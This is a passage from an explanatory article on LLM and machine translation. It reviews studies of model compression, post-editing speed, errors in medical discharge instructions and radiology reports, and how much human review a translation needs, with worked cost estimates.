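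$$\sum_t\sum_v P_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{P_{\text{student}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary at each position $t$. A human translation of *Heute gehe ich in den Park* shows only that one translator began with "Today". A teacher's probabilities can also show that "I'm" was nearly as good a start.

### No free lunch at WMT26

*Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on equal terms. Thirteen teams submitted complete systems, which the organisers ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In the main track, every team had to compress Gemma 3 12B. A second track allowed any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters before compression. The table gives CometKiwi-XXL scores for quality and average speed in characters per second.

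| System | Size (GiB) | Speed | Czech–German | English–Chinese | English–Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, uncompressed | 22.7 | 735 | 56.3 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| 8-bit, organisers' baseline | 12.3 | 393 | 56.4 | 76.8 | 61.1 |
| 8-bit, TahomaMT | 10.7 | 5,591 | 56.2 | 76.7 | 61.0 |
| 4-bit, TahomaMT | 6.0 | 4,890 | 54.9 | 75.7 | 62.1 |
| 25% of feed-forward neurons pruned, 4-bit | 5.7 | 5,015 | 53.7 | 72.5 | 70.7 |
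| 50% pruned, retrained, 4-bit | 4.3 | 5,475 | 44.3 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Weights replaced by binary factors | 2.3 | 3,160 | 27.4 | – | – |
| Gemma 4 12B, 4-bit (second track) | 9.6 | 1,070 | 58.7 | 79.1 | 68.2 |

Quantisation caused little or no loss of quality, while heavy pruning ruined the translations even after retraining. The easiest improvement was to start from a newer model. Gemma 4 in 4-bit form scored higher than the uncompressed Gemma 3 in all three language pairs.

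The two 8-bit versions of Gemma 3 differ mainly in the software that runs them. The baseline was slower than the uncompressed model, while TahomaMT's version was more than seven times as fast as the uncompressed model. Even with one text at a time, TahomaMT's version produced 354 characters per second and the baseline produced 24. Given such a large difference, slow software could plausibly explain much of Llama 2's 30 seconds.

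The quality scores should be treated with some caution because the organisers had no references or human ratings yet. One pruned model scored 9 points higher than the original on CometKiwi for Egyptian Arabic, but slightly worse on MetricX. Its output may have drifted towards Modern Standard Arabic, which metrics overrated in 2025. Averages could also hide a rise in rare, serious errors.

An alternative to compressing a large model is to use a smaller one specialised for translation. In *Hy-MT2* (2026), an LLM judge scored translations of specialist texts. Tencent's models with 1.8, 7 and 30 billion parameters averaged 91.1, 92.8 and 93.7, compared with 94.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

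Self-hosting a model saves money only at high volume. At an assumed $3 an hour, an H100 costs about $2,190 a month. The same money would buy translation of about 110 million characters from a service that charges $20 per million, or about 550 million from GPT-6.2 Sol without reasoning. TahomaMT's 8-bit system could translate that much in little more than a day, so most buyers would be paying for a machine that sat idle for most of the month.

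### How much time revision saves

*Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care* (Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time post-editing saved the translation team at a Finnish public authority in 2024. Four translators worked on ordinary texts, mostly from Finnish into Swedish. They translated about half the segments themselves and corrected GPT-4's output for the rest.

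Post-editing was 14% faster on average, at 2.75 characters per second compared with 2.40. Individuals ranged from 2% slower to 102% faster. The study also reports a 37% average that weights each translator equally, but this depends heavily on one person who contributed 102 of the 908 segments. Without that translator, it falls to about 15%. The team accepted only 11% of the Swedish segments unchanged and edited roughly half the words.

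GPT-4 received single segments without a glossary, so a current LLM given the whole document should do better. Even so, a 14% saving is no larger than the saving from a dedicated model for English and Finnish in an earlier study cited by Martikainen and colleagues.

The amount of editing also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about 8 edits per 100 words of specialist text, while experts in language technology made over 10 more. LLMs edit even more heavily. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models revised drafts by human translators and rewrote 87 to 99% of the segments, whereas a human reviser changed 52%. The models also tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite freer ones. An organisation that uses an LLM as a reviser should therefore ask it to list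 errors and let a person make the changes.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting suspicious words saved time for 42 professional post-editors. The benefit depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed, and highlights made by people were only modestly different from automatic ones. Better error detection may therefore do little for revisers unless the way they use the highlights also improves.

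### Harmful errors in medical texts

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translations with the output of Microsoft's dedicated translation model on 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. Translators rated both versions without knowing which was which. The table shows how many translations of each kind contained an error that could at least delay care.

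| Language | Sections, professional | Sections, machine | Whole instructions, professional | Whole instructions, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 12% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 14% | 41% | 38% | 82% |
| Simplified Chinese | 20% | 52% | 59% | 88% |
| Somali | 13% | 92% | 32% | 97% |

The professional translations also contained many errors, so hospitals should have a second person check human work too. The Spanish result is less reassuring for whole instructions than for sections. The difference between 4 and 8 faulty instructions out of 34 is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one.

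The hospital had rejected an LLM after testing it on two instructions per language, partly because it feared hallucination. Evidence on LLMs is thinner. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations from 2024, and five in those from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. But ChatGPT-4 translated only four short texts into three languages, and zero failures in 12 translations is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The review *Beyond translation* cites a larger comparison in which GPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, GPT-4 got about 89% right and Google 80%, and up to 6% of instruction sets contained potentially harmful errors.

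Automatic checks don't yet remove the need for a human reader. Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but not fail-safe*, had eight radiologists assess DeepL's English translations of 310 German reports. The radiologists rated 65% of the translations as good or excellent and 11% as poor or unusable. For 30 reports that all eight had read, the researchers tested whether metrics or LLM judges, including GPT-5.1, could identify the translations that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. None did significantly better than chance. However, the radiologists hardly agreed on these ratings (an alpha of 0.08), so the ratings were an unreliable target. They agreed much more on which words to correct, and a model trained on their corrections had some success in finding the passages that most of them edited.

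### Why revisers miss fluent errors

Revisers of older machine translation could often find mistakes by looking for bad grammar, repetition or words left in the source language. Vasileva and Sim found such repetition much easier to detect than an LLM's fluent additions. When every sentence reads well, revisers have to compare each one with the source. A reader who doesn't know the source language can only judge whether the text makes sense.

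| Meaning of the source | Translation | Visible without the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Expect changes in sensation after surgery | Changes in poetry | Yes |
| Check that the feeding tube is in the right place | Check the test tube | Probably |
| I feel unwell and need my rescue medicine | I feel unwell | No |
| Increased sclerosis (hardening of tissue) | Multiple sclerosis | No |

The first three examples come from Martos and colleagues and the last from Seibold and colleagues. "Multiple sclerosis" is dangerous because it is a phrase that readers expect in a medical report. Reading the source sentence before its translation may help, since a fluent draft can lead the reviser to misread the source to match it.

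None of these studies counted the errors that revisers missed in LLM output. The closest evidence comes from Popov and colleagues, who found that WMT's annotators had missed most of the severe errors that professional linguists marked. Human review can still help a great deal. In *Comparing ChatGPT-4 and Human Translation of an Outcome Questionnaire*, the human translation of a medical questionnaire was at first better than ChatGPT-4's on every measure, but the two did not differ significantly after people had tested and corrected both.

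### Deciding who checks what

How much checking a translation needs depends on how serious an error would be and how well the system has done in a test on similar texts in the same language pair.

| An error would cause | Good test results | Poor results or no test |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | Publish raw, with a label | Have a native speaker read a sample before publishing |
| A complaint or lost sale | Check flagged segments | Revise everything |
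| Injury, legal liability or loss of rights | Revise everything | Translate by hand, with a second translator as reviser |

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations in health care when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights.

Suppose a company wants to translate 2,000 help pages of 500 words each from English into German. The error rates and human prices in this example are assumptions. GPT-6.2 Sol with reasoning would cost about $42. Revision costs 5 cents a word and translation by hand 12 cents. Forty of the machine-translated pages contain a serious error, and a reviser corrects 80% of the errors in the pages they read. A detector flags 200 pages, including 25 of the 40 with serious errors. Translation by hand, followed by revision, leaves four serious errors.

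| Option | Human cost | Serious errors left | Extra cost per further error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish raw | $0 | 40 | – |
| Check flagged pages | $5,000 | 20 | $250 |
| Revise everything | $50,000 | 8 | $3,750 |
| Translate by hand and revise | $170,000 | 4 | $30,000 |

If a serious error costs the company $100 on average, it should publish the raw output. At $1,000 it should check the flagged pages, and at $10,000 it should revise everything. Translating by hand makes sense only if an error costs more than $30,000.

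The second option is worthwhile only if the detector works. If it flagged pages at random, the reviser would correct about three errors for $5,000, the same rate per dollar as revising everything. The price of revision is also based on a good draft. If post-editing were only 14% faster than translating, as in Finland, a fair price would be about 10.5 cents a word, and revising every page would cost $105,000.
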